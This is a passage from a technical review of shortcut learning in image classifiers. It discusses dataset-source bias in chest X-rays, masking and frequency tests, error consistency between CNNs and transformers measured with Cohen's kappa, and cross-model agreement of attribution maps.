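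The untouched X-rays would have been trivial to tell apart by collection, since each collection has its own markers and annotations. Dack and Dai therefore cropped every image to a box around the lungs and covered the top two corners, where such marks usually appear, with black patches. They also made three versions that removed more of the image. One kept only the lung and heart tissue. Another replaced the X-ray with a segmentation program's map of 14 body structures, which contained anatomy but no X-ray texture. The last reduced that map to thin white outlines.

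The table gives each network's F1 score in per cent, averaged over the four collections. F1 combines the share of a collection's images that the network classifies correctly with the share of its predictions for that collection that are correct. For ResNet50, F1 and accuracy were almost identical.

| Version of the X-ray | AlexNet | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, corners covered | 97.8 | 99.3 | 95.4 |
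| Lungs and heart only | 95.5 | 99.0 | 91.6 |
| Map of body structures | 85.5 | 86.6 | 68.4 |
| Outlines only | 86.3 | 88.6 | 61.3 |

All three networks could still identify the source without the metal tokens and printed text. Zech and colleagues had found something similar with a single architecture, which could identify the hospital from most individual regions of an X-ray. The two CNNs scored within about three and a half points of each other on every version. The transformer scored close to them on real X-ray tissue but far lower on maps and outlines. Dack and Dai suggest that maps and outlines may lack the structural cues that attention needs. They also mention that transformers are unstable to train, and theirs used a learning rate one-tenth of the CNNs', so the gap may not come from the architecture alone.

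Further tests, all on ResNet50, help narrow down what the networks detect. Shrinking the cropped images to 32×32 pixels left the score at 93.7%, so very fine traces of scanning or compression are an unlikely explanation. Cutting the images into patches and shuffling the patches also had little effect (97.8%). Shuffling every pixel, which destroys texture and shape but keeps the brightness values, reduced the score to 62.5%. This is still far above chance, so the brightness values alone carry a good deal of information about the source.

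Dack and Dai conclude that pixel intensity and texture drive the bias and that anatomical structure is "largely irrelevant". They seem right about intensity and texture, but "largely irrelevant" is too strong, because a ResNet50 given only outlines identified the correct dataset for 88.6% of images. The network may have used the relative size of the lungs, since Dack and Dai found that the left lung fills 16.8% of the average PadChest image but only 12.2% of the average CheXpert image. Texture may still be the easier cue when both are present.

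Dack and Dai's heatmaps show that comparing maps can mislead. Grad-CAM maps of the ResNet50 trained on cropped images mostly highlight the lungs, which would look reassuring in a pneumonia network because doctors look there too. But this network was classifying images by data collection, and it probably used the texture of the lung tissue as rendered by each collection's scanners and software. On the maps of body structures, Grad-CAM's highlights looked fairly random when Dack and Dai used only the last layer. In the supplement to *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, maps of the same network averaged over all layers cover a broader range of organs and look less random.

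### From finding the source to using it

Source classification has the same limit as Zech and colleagues' network for identifying hospitals. It shows that AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and vision transformers can all find features that identify a dataset, but not that they would use those features in an ordinary task such as diagnosis. Even when the source helps to predict a disease, one architecture might use it heavily and another hardly at all.

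The features that identify a source needn't be artefacts. The larger lungs in PadChest might reflect how technicians positioned the patients or who the patients were. Dack and Dai raise the possibility that hidden demographic differences help the networks, and a diagnostic network could legitimately use some of those differences.

If every image with a disease comes from one collection and every image without it comes from another, a network that learns to identify the source will also get every diagnosis right. In such a dataset, identifying the source is almost the same as using it to diagnose. Many researchers built datasets like this early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of infected patients were available.

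DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this practice to study it. Their Dataset I combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, which other researchers had gathered from publications and websites, with 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. Dataset II, meant as a fairer case, used positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, although they came from separate collections (BIMCV-COVID-19+ and PadChest) and different periods. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on new images from that dataset and on images from the other.

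Networks trained on Dataset I did very well on new images from Dataset I, but lost half their predictive performance on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II showed the same pattern in reverse, so taking all the images from one region had not solved the problem. The loss persisted when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. They checked this because "COVID-19" might have meant different things in the two datasets. X-rays chosen for publication probably show visible disease, whereas many of the Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test.

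The main model was a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet. The other two were an AlexNet trained from random weights and a logistic regression (a linear classifier) trained on fixed features from an ImageNet-trained DenseNet-121. Some earlier research had suggested that simpler models might be less prone to shortcuts, but the two simpler models' performance fell at least as much as the DenseNet's when they were tested on the other dataset. This is better evidence than source classification, because the models were trained to detect a disease and evidently relied on something specific to one dataset, but it doesn't show that they relied on the same thing.

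To find out what the main network used, DeGrave and colleagues edited features of the X-rays that its attribution maps had highlighted. They swapped the left/right markers between one COVID-19 image and one negative image. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images, also raised the odds sharply. These edits are direct evidence of reliance, but only for one design and a few images. The same swap on the AlexNet would have shown whether it also relied on the marker.

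An external test set can also miss shortcuts that it shares with the internal dataset. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front, about as well on the external images as on the internal ones. If either correlates with COVID-19 in both datasets, a network can use it and still do well on the external test.

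*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut. If a network that detects only image sharpness can separate a dataset's COVID-19 cases from the others, sharpness is a possible shortcut in that dataset. DenseNet versions of these detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

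### Hiding the part that ought to matter

The result of a masking test means different things depending on whether the network was trained on masked images. If a researcher trains a network on whole images and masks only the test images, a fall in performance probably means the network relied on the hidden part, but it may also have failed because it had never seen an X-ray with the middle blacked out. Training a new network on masked images removes the second explanation. If that network performs well, however, this shows only that the rest of the image contains enough information to predict the label, and a network trained on whole images might ignore that information.

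*Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, labelled for five conditions, and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from Chákṣu, labelled for glaucoma. The team made five versions of each dataset. One kept the whole images. Two removed the lungs (or, in the eye photographs, the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma), one along the exact outline and the other in a rectangular box. The last two kept only the outlined region or only the box. The team trained a separate network on each version and tested every network on all five.

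For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, all five networks scored an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93 when the training and test images had the same masking. Even for pneumonia, the network trained on images with a box covering the lungs cut out reached an AUC of at least 0.74. The region outside the lungs therefore contains a lot of information about the labels.

Only the results for the network trained on whole X-rays bear on reliance. For effusion, that network scored 0.86 on images without lungs and 0.47, no better than guessing, on images containing only the lungs. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.91 when the test images kept the whole box around the lungs, which suggests that it relied on something beside or between them. Some of that could be legitimate evidence, because the fluid in an effusion collects around the lungs and an exact outline may cut it off. But a radiology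 resident recognised only 2 of the 35 conditions in the images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

The glaucoma results looked much more reassuring at first, because the networks did best with the disc and badly without it. The network trained and tested on whole images had an AUC of 0.68, the one with only the outlined disc 0.78, and the ones without the disc 0.58 and 0.44. Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the outlines for one diagnosis but not the other. For the network trained on discs alone, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0. It had apparently learned to use the size of the disc, which by itself is not a sign of glaucoma. A masking test can show that a network relies on the right region, but it could not reveal this artefact because the artefact was within that region.

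All of these results come from one network design, an ImageNet-trained DenseNet-121. They are good evidence that PadChest and Chákṣu contain usable shortcuts, but they don't show whether a VGG or a transformer would use them. Sourget and colleagues say their published code can easily be adapted to other models, so this comparison would not be difficult.

### Keeping only a few frequencies

Researchers can also mask an image by frequency instead of by location. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine edges and textures (high frequencies). If a network still recognises a class after a filter has removed nearly all of these patterns, the few that remain may be a *frequency shortcut*.

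Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for frequency shortcuts in four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they tested random sets of frequency blocks, kept the sets that gave the network the lowest error, and repeated the process inside those sets with smaller blocks. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remained. They counted a class as having a shortcut if the network recognised more than a chosen share of its images from those frequencies alone.

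| Network | Classes above 10% | Classes above 50% | Classes above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 1 |

CCT is a compact transformer that begins with convolutional layers. By this measure, CNNs and transformers both have frequency shortcuts, though to different degrees. CCT and ResNet50 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet (80.6% and 80.1%), but CCT has more than four times as many classes above the 50% mark. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because Wang and colleagues used networks that other people had trained, possibly with different procedures.

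The study doesn't show whether both types of network relied on the same frequencies, because it searched each network separately and compared the number of classes, not the frequencies. Comparing the chosen frequencies directly would also be misleading. When Wang and colleagues repeated the search five times on a single ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, it selected different frequencies each time, although the filtered images showed similar stripes and textures. Two networks could therefore use the same texture even if the search selected different frequencies for each. A better test would be to give a transformer the images filtered for a ResNet, as other researchers have tested one model on pixel subsets chosen for another.

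These results are also limited evidence of reliance, because they show that a few frequencies are enough for the network but not whether it would fail without them. Wang and colleagues make this point about CCT, which seems to use other information as well. The frequencies are not necessarily dataset artefacts, either. Most correspond to textures, and classes with shortcuts did better than other classes on a newly collected ImageNet test set, but worse on cartoons, paintings and other renditions, where the usual textures are missing.

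The networks do agree at a coarser level. On CIFAR-10, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers all had strong shortcuts for aeroplanes and birds. The two deeper networks had fewer strong shortcuts overall but still had some. This fits the group's earlier finding in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) that greater capacity does not fully prevent frequency shortcuts.

### The copyright tag on the horses

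A model doesn't necessarily pick up every artefact a dataset offers, as a well-known case from the photograph collection PASCAL VOC 2007 shows. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two models that recognise the collection's 20 kinds of object. They used a deep CNN and a Fisher-vector classifier, an older method that isn't a neural network. The Fisher-vector classifier describes many small patches of the image, measures how they deviate from a vocabulary of typical patches, averages the results into one long list of numbers and gives that list to a linear classifier.

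Heatmaps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation to see what each model used. This method passes the model's score for a class backwards through the network, layer by layer. At each layer it divides the score among the inputs according to how much each contributed, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the original score.

On horses, the two models were almost equally good, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher-vector classifier and 81.6% for the deep network. (Average precision measures how well a model ranks the pictures that contain a horse above those that don't.) But the Fisher-vector classifier relied on a dataset artefact, a copyright tag on some of the horse photographs, and the deep network relied on it much less. According to Wang and colleagues, about one fifth of the dataset's horse images carry such a tag.

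The two classifiers also relied on different features for other classes. For boats, the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps mostly highlighted the water, while the deep network's highlighted the boat. For sheep, the Fisher-vector classifier used the texture of the wool and the surrounding grass, while the deep network used the animal's outline. The accuracy gap was large for sheep (49.6% against 74.0%) but small for boats (70.9% against 77.2%), so accuracy alone would have been little help in detecting the problem with boats and no help with horses.

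This is a counterexample to the idea that all models will rely equally on an artefact that predicts the label. Its relevance to a VGG and a ResNet is less clear, because they are much more similar to each other than either is to a Fisher-vector classifier. The Fisher-vector classifier and the deep network also differed in more than their design. The classifier worked on high-resolution images and the network on smaller ones, and Bach and colleagues say that the lower resolution made wool texture harder for the network to detect. It would impair detection of a line of small print at least as much. The classifier was trained on the 2007 edition of the dataset and the network on the 2012 edition. The network had also been trained beforehand on another large collection of photographs, so it may have had good features for recognising horses before it was trained on images with the tag.

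### Pretraining as a rival explanation

In all of these audits, shared pretraining may explain why two networks pick up the same artefact or why a network ignores one.

Features from earlier training can be enough to identify an image's source. Liu and He froze a vision transformer that had learned from ImageNet without labels and had never been trained on images from their three web collections. They then trained a single linear layer on top of it to identify which collection an image came from. This model scored 76.2%, compared with 82.9% for a transformer of the same design trained in full on the task. In a medical parallel, DeGrave and colleagues' logistic regression used fixed features learned from ImageNet photographs and still failed to generalise to the other X-ray dataset.

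Networks can learn shortcuts without pretraining, however, since DeGrave and colleagues' AlexNet started from random weights and lost just as much. The planted-noise experiments also support this. Pretraining may still change how much a network relies on shortcuts. Sourget and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Juodelyte and colleagues that compared CNNs pretrained on ImageNet with CNNs pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical scans. The two groups performed about equally well on ordinary chest X-ray and CT tests, but shortcuts affected the ImageNet group more.

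Most of the comparisons above can't separate this effect from that of architecture. DeGrave and colleagues' DenseNet and AlexNet differ in both design and starting weights, so if they had relied on different artefacts, either difference could have been the cause. To separate the two, researchers would need to train each architecture twice on the same X-rays, once from random weights and once from ImageNet weights, and then test how all the networks respond to edits of the same markers. If a pretrained VGG responded more like a pretrained DenseNet than like a VGG trained from scratch, the ImageNet photographs they shared would explain the agreement better than any property of convolutional networks.

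## Whether different networks make the same errors

In Liu and He's experiment, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 correctly identified the source of a photograph almost equally often, but not necessarily on the same photographs. If two networks rely on the same artefact, they should both go wrong on images where it is missing or misleading, such as an X-ray of a collapsed lung with no chest tube. A researcher can look for these shared errors using only a list of which test images each network classified correctly, without guessing what the artefact is, editing images or producing attribution maps.

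### How to measure error consistency

Two accurate networks agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Error consistency corrects for this. Suppose the networks have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent. The share of images that both get right or both get wrong would then be

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings, measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this:

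κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa is 1 if the networks err on exactly the same images, 0 if they share as many errors as chance would produce, and negative if they tend to err on different images.

For example, suppose network A is right on 80 of 100 images and network B on 70. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If both networks are right on 67 images and both are wrong on 17, the observed agreement is 0.84 and kappa is (0.84 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.58. Network B is wrong on 17 of the 20 images that network A gets wrong. If their errors were independent, it would be wrong on about 6 of them.

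Networks with different accuracies can't reach a kappa of 1. In this example, A is right on ten more images than B, so they must disagree on at least ten, which limits their agreement to 0.9 and their kappa to 0.74. The maximum kappa drops quickly as the accuracy gap widens, so a low kappa may reflect that gap more than a difference in method.

Kappa also doesn't measure which wrong answer a model gives. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, compared a ResNet and several vision transformers with people on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The transformers were closer to people by kappa, but the ResNet was closer by a measure of which category each model mistook for which, and the two measures were uncorrelated. The wrong answer matters for studying artefacts because two networks that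 both rely on a planted square will give the same wrong label, the one the square predicts.

Kappa can also be undefined for such networks. If both classify by the square on every image that carries the wrong square, both are wrong on all of those images. Observed and expected agreement are then both 1, so the formula gives 0/0, even though both networks rely completely on the same artefact. Kappa is informative only when each network gets a fair number of images right and a fair number wrong.

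### Sixteen CNNs on altered images

In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues calculated kappa for 16 CNNs trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, Inception and several versions of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. Networks make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, so the main comparisons used three kinds of altered image. *Edge* images resemble line drawings, *silhouettes* show the object in solid black, and *cue-conflict* images give one object the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people sorted the same images into 16 categories.

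On all three kinds of image, the CNNs agreed with one another more than the people did. Networks from the same family agreed somewhat more on average than networks from different families, but the highest kappa, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on the edge images. These two networks differ greatly in depth and in how their layers are connected.

The CNNs agreed much less with people than with each other. On the cue-conflict images, the average kappa between two people was 0.331, compared with 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. ResNet-50's kappa with CORnet-S, a recurrent network that its designers modelled on the primate visual system, was 0.711.

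The kappa of 0.793 looks less impressive given that DenseNet-121 recognised only 24% of the 160 edge images and ResNet-18 only 20%. At these accuracies, it means that DenseNet-121 also recognised about 30 of the 32 images that ResNet-18 got right, where chance would produce an overlap of about 8. So the networks shared a few successes and both failed on nearly all the other images. They may have detected the same features in the drawings they both recognised, but kappa would also be high if both networks tended to label any line drawing "clock". Both would then get the clocks right and the rest wrong, even if neither could recognise a clock.

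*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found an average kappa of only 0.23 between networks on images also shown to monkeys, about the same as between the monkeys (0.22). The paper attributes the much higher values in the 2020 study to biases in the decoders, which turn a network's features into a choice of category. A shared bias would still be a real similarity between the networks, and it might come from their shared training data, but it would not be evidence that they rely on the same image feature.

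### The shortcut hypothesis

Why should such different networks make the same errors? Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, suggested that the cause may be shortcuts in the training data. They had compared 52 models, including vision transformers and networks trained without labels, and found that most of them made very similar errors on sketches. If a dataset offers an easy shortcut, any sufficiently flexible model trained on it may learn that shortcut, whatever its architecture. (This would also help explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others.)

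They derived two predictions from this hypothesis. First, two networks of the same design trained on very different datasets should agree less than two networks of different designs trained on the same dataset. Second, a ResNet-50 should agree more with a flexible model, such as a vision transformer, than with a model whose design prevents it from using many of the available cues. They chose BagNet-9, which processes images only in very small patches, as the constrained model, and Stylized-ImageNet as the different dataset. Stylized-ImageNet repaints each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting, so that texture no longer helps to predict the label.

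The table gives the kappa for each pair on five sets of test images. Every network was trained on ordinary ImageNet except where stated.

| Pair | Sketch | Stylised | Edge | Silhouette | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50 and vision transformer (ViT-S) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
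| ResNet-50 and BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Both predictions held on all five sets, though sometimes only by a small margin. On silhouettes, changing the dataset lowered kappa only from 0.71 to 0.67, a difference that could easily be chance with 160 images. On cue-conflict images, the transformer's lead over BagNet-9 was also only 0.04. Geirhos and colleagues point out both weak results and suggest that BagNet-9 may still be flexible enough to learn something close to ResNet-50's rule for cue-conflict images. They add that the hypothesis may also be wrong, and they think a better test would compare increasingly constrained versions of one model.

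Differences in accuracy could explain some of the largest gaps in the table. In the 2020 experiments, the standard ResNet-50 recognised only 14% of the edge images. If training on Stylized-ImageNet raised that to 50%, the kappa between the two ResNets could not exceed 0.28, even if the second network recognised every image that the first did. The same problem probably affects the stylised test images, since one of the two ResNets had trained on similar images. Without the accuracies, we can't tell how much of the fall to 0.09 or 0.10 comes from a change in the cues the network uses.

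The first prediction is also not specific to shortcuts. Any theory on which training data shape a network's errors more than its architecture does would predict the same result, whether the networks learn a shortcut from the data or perfectly legitimate features. The experiment is better evidence that the *data* matter than that shortcuts do. Even then, architecture is not irrelevant, because the transformer agreed with ResNet-50 less than VGG-16 did on every set. (The transformer came from a different software library, so differences in training might also contribute.)

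### Are some images simply hard?

Networks could also share errors because some images are hard for any network. VGG and ResNet may both misclassify a photograph of a dog half hidden behind a sofa, even if they use quite different features to recognise dogs. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares models with people, shows that kappa is a rescaled covariance. For two networks, the difference between observed and expected agreement is twice the covariance of their correct answers. Anything that makes both networks more likely to succeed on one image than on another therefore raises kappa, whether it is a shared artefact or a clear view of the object.

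Networks seem to find the same ordinary photographs hard. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models, including AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and Inception, to explain why researchers could reuse one test set for years without the results becoming unreliable. Across all 2,145 pairs, the two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with an expected 62% if their errors had been independent. These averages correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.6.

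A follow-up, *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), measured how often the weaker of two models is right when the stronger one is wrong. In the worked example above, this happens on 3 images out of 100, compared with 14 if the errors were independent. The follow-up found that the more accurate an ImageNet model is, the less often weaker models are right where it is wrong. One would expect this if the models roughly agree on which images are easy and which are hard, and the better models also get more of the hard ones right.

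In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) started with a ResNet-18 and changed one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the optimiser, the random starting weights, the order of the training images or the sample of images used. Error consistency (kappa) stayed at around 0.7 each time. Changing the architecture made no more difference than letting the graphics card introduce tiny random variations. The result was the same when they started from a VGG-11 or a DenseNet-121. Error consistency between architectures was therefore about as high as between retrained copies of the same network, which is the retraining baseline used for attribution maps.

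All 13 networks in this experiment were right on 48.2% of ImageNet's validation images, and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If every image had been equally hard and the networks' errors independent, all 13 would have been right on less than 1% of the images and wrong on almost none. Meding and colleagues found a similar pattern in 11 models they chose to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a BagNet and CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. They classed 46.0% of images as "trivial" (at least 10 of the 11 models were right) and 11.5% as "impossible" (at least 10 were wrong). Wrong labels explain only a small part of this.

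They then removed the trivial and impossible images and recalculated kappa on the remaining 42.5%. For many pairs it dropped close to zero. They concluded that architecture and training do affect what a network learns, but that the very easy and very hard images hide this effect.

This last step is weaker than it looks, because the models' agreement determined which images to remove. In the worked example, if we discard 46 of the 67 images that both networks got right and 12 of the 17 that both got wrong, kappa falls from 0.58 to 0.16, although neither network's answers have changed. Meding and colleagues reply that two models could still agree on the images that remain. That is true, but removing images on which nearly all the models agree will still tend to lower kappa.

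Their experiment with people provides better evidence because it doesn't depend on the models' agreement in the same way. When people with no background in machine learning were shown one trivial and one impossible image, they picked the one that was easier for networks 81.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a second experiment, observers judged how many kinds of object each image contained and whether anything about its presentation was odd. Average model accuracy was 0.61 for images with a normal presentation and 0.34 for those with a very odd one. So at least some of the shared errors occur on images that are visibly unusual or cluttered. Meding and colleagues say that these factors don't fully explain the difficulty and that its cause is still unknown.

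If the images alone made some errors inevitable, however, training data should have little effect on which images a network gets wrong. The 2021 table uses the same test images in every row, yet kappa on sketches fell from 0.74 to 0.44 when one network was trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues also found that, on sketches, some models trained on hundreds of millions of images made errors more like those of people than like those of standard networks. One of the models closest to people, SWSL, used ordinary ResNet designs but had trained on 940 million images. In 2020, people and CNNs saw the same cue-conflict images but made very different errors, so images can be hard for networks trained on ImageNet without being hard in general.

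Both explanations can hold for the same image. An "impossible" photograph might show a boat on a trailer, and the networks might fail on it because they learned to recognise boats partly by the water around them. People could still predict that the image would be hard, because it looks odd. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could plant an artefact that predicts the label in most training images, train a VGG and a ResNet with and without it, and test all four networks on the same clean images. If the artefact causes shared errors, the two networks trained with it should agree more than the two trained without it.

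### What newer models add

Recent studies mostly compare models' errors with people's rather than with other models'. Finding that two networks both make very unhuman errors doesn't show whether their errors are alike. They may make the same ones, as the CNNs did in 2020, or different ones.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 vision models, including large transformers trained on web images, on six kinds of artificial distortion that are rare even on the web. One covers the photograph with small square "stickers" cut from other images, and another lays a checkerboard of bright and dark tiles over it. Nineteen people classified a total of 11,400 distorted images. The best models matched or beat the best person on accuracy, but their errors were no more human-like than those of older models. The kappa between models and people is given as 0 to 0.4 in the main text and 0.15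 to 0.45 in a figure caption.

At the strongest setting, the stickers cover about 92% of the object. Some transformers still did better than people on the sticker images, and Li and colleagues suspect that these models used whatever background remained visible. If so, several modern models may share a shortcut. But *LAION-C* reports no kappa between models, so we can't tell from it whether they succeed and fail on the same images.

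Comparisons with people also become harder to interpret as models become more accurate. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's kappa with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. On the checkerboard images in *LAION-C*, for example, one large transformer was right 98.6% of the time and the average person 53.1%. At those accuracies, kappa can't exceed about 0.03, however similar their methods are. Accuracy gaps don't explain all the low values, though. Over all six distortions, the same transformer averaged 57.8% and people 47.0%, which would allow a kappa of nearly 0.8.

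Small differences between models are also hard to measure. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated the results of the 2021 benchmark with confidence intervals and found that each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. People still agreed with one another more than models agreed with people, but agreement varied widely between pairs of people. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, the average kappa between two observers was 0.489, and pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

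The newest figure here for agreement between models is 0.23, from the 2025 study that used the monkeys' images. It is far below the 0.56 to 0.74 reported for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 in 2021, which shows that no single number describes how similar networks' errors are. The studies used different images and different ways of turning features into answers, so the drop doesn't show that networks have become less alike.

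### The same errors by different steps

Even if two networks had a kappa of 1 on a large and varied test set, they might still use different strategies. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, produce the same sorted list, so nobody could tell them apart by their outputs alone, but they sort it in different ways. Quicksort picks one item, puts the smaller items on one side of it and the larger ones on the other, and then does the same on each side. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts the halves separately and merges them.

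Reliance is easier to establish than strategy in one respect, because it depends only on outputs. If two networks gave the same output for every possible image, including every edited X-ray, they would rely on the same features to the same degree, even if they computed their outputs differently. But kappa is calculated only from whether each answer is right or wrong on the test images.

Two networks can make identical errors on such a set while relying on different artefacts, if those artefacts occur together. Suppose one network detects a collapsed lung by the chest tube, and another by the monitoring leads that doctors attach to the same patients. Both will detect the collapsed lung in treated patients and miss it in untreated ones, so their kappa could be close to 1. Removing the tube from an X-ray but not the leads would change the first network's prediction but not the second's.

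## Direct comparisons of attribution maps across architectures

In principle, attribution maps could distinguish the two collapsed-lung networks, because one network's map should highlight the chest tube and the other's the monitoring leads. But few researchers have measured how similar the maps of different architectures are, and their results range from close agreement to almost none. They also used ordinary datasets with no planted artefacts, so their comparisons can show whether two networks' maps highlight the same place but cannot on their own show that the networks rely on an artefact there.

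### Eighty-one networks and their average map

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) made the largest comparison in *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*. They compared 81 publicly available networks trained on ImageNet, including versions of AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, ResNet and DenseNet, to find which parts of an image most of them use. They also fine-tuned 85 networks to recognise bird species in the CUB-200-2011 photograph collection.

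For each image, they made a LIME map for every network, using the same division of the image into regions, and combined the maps into a single *consensus*. If Lᵢₖ is the coefficient of region k in network i's map, the consensus for that region is

cₖ = (1/m) Σᵢ Lᵢₖ² / ‖Lᵢ‖,

where m is the number of networks and ‖Lᵢ‖ is the length of map i, treated as a vector. Squaring gives extra weight to each network's strongest regions and ignores whether a region raises or lowers the score. Dividing by the length partly corrects for networks whose coefficients are larger overall. A network's *consensus score* is the cosine similarity between its own map and the consensus, averaged over all the images. Cosine similarity is 1 when two maps are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.

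DenseNet-161 (0.849), ResNet-152 (0.846) and VGG-16 (0.821) scored about the same, while GoogLeNet (0.734) and AlexNet (0.594) scored lower. The order of the five networks was the same with SmoothGrad maps, which score single pixels.

Networks with higher consensus scores also tended to be more accurate. On ImageNet, the correlation between consensus score and accuracy was 0.81 with LIME and 0.78 with SmoothGrad, and on the birds it was 0.91 and 0.88. Networks such as AlexNet, which are both inaccurate and far from the consensus, probably account for much of this correlation. The 16 ResNets showed no positive correlation. For example, a modified ResNet-152 with 80.1% accuracy had a consensus score of 0.793, while the plain ResNet-18, with 71.5% accuracy, scored 0.816.

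Most of the 81 networks are fairly accurate, so the consensus is largely the average of accurate networks, and AlexNet may score low simply because it is unusual. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so if an artefact helps to predict the label throughout a collection, a network that uses it will do better on the test images. It will also be closer to the consensus if most other networks use the artefact too. Good networks may therefore agree without having converged on the right features.

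Li and colleagues checked whether the scores depend on which networks contribute to the consensus. They formed 20 smaller groups of networks and found that the 16 ResNets' scores in these groups had a mean correlation of 0.96 with their original scores. But each group contained all 16 ResNets and only 10 to 20 other networks, so the test doesn't show what would happen in a group with few ResNets.

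### Why a map that matches a bird says little about artefacts

The bird photographs come with an outline of each bird, so Li and colleagues could measure how well each map separated the bird from its background. They used average precision, which is high when the bird's pixels have higher scores than the background's. With LIME, average precision was 0.34 for AlexNet's maps and 0.64 for DenseNet-161's, and it was higher for the consensus than for any single network.

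This is some evidence against one kind of shortcut. If most networks recognised gulls by the sea behind them, the consensus should have highlighted the sea. The result is much weaker evidence about artefacts in general, partly because averaging dilutes features that only some networks use. Suppose 20 of 81 networks rely on a watermark in the corner of a photograph, and all 81 rely to some degree on the animal. In a simple average, the watermark would have about a quarter of the strength it has in those 20 maps. The consensus would still match the animal well, even though about a quarter of the networks relied on the watermark.

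A small or rare artefact, such as the copyright tag on some PASCAL VOC horse images, could go unnoticed even if every network used it, because it would hardly change a score averaged over whole images and then over a dataset.

Some artefacts are also inside the object's outline. In the glaucoma photographs, for example, a network used the size of the optic disc, and a map that matched the disc perfectly would have looked ideal. One network could rely on a bird's beak and another on its wing pattern, and both could produce maps that roughly match the bird.

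How well the consensus matches objects' outlines depends on the kind of photograph. Nearly every image in these datasets shows one main object, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. When they tried the method on photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects, the consensus didn't always match the outlines.

### Six networks that predict whether a picture looks real

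Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures, a task in which the evidence need not be in one central object. The pictures came from the AIGCIQA2023 dataset, for which 25 people rated 2,400 images on how natural they looked and, separately, on their quality. Re Depaolini and Hasson excluded pictures that were not meant to look real, such as illustrations, and kept 1,367.

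Re Depaolini and Hasson used VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152, DenseNet-161, EfficientNet-B3 (a more recent CNN) and Barlow Twins, a ResNet-50 trained on unlabelled images. All six networks were *frozen*, meaning that their filters were not trained any further. Only a small added network, the head, was trained to turn their features into a rating. They trained ten heads for each network, with different random starting weights and different splits of the images into training and test sets.

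The predictions correlated moderately well with the average human rating, from 0.50 for EfficientNet-B3 to 0.63 for DenseNet-161. Even a perfect model could reach only about 0.82, because people don't fully agree about what looks authentic.

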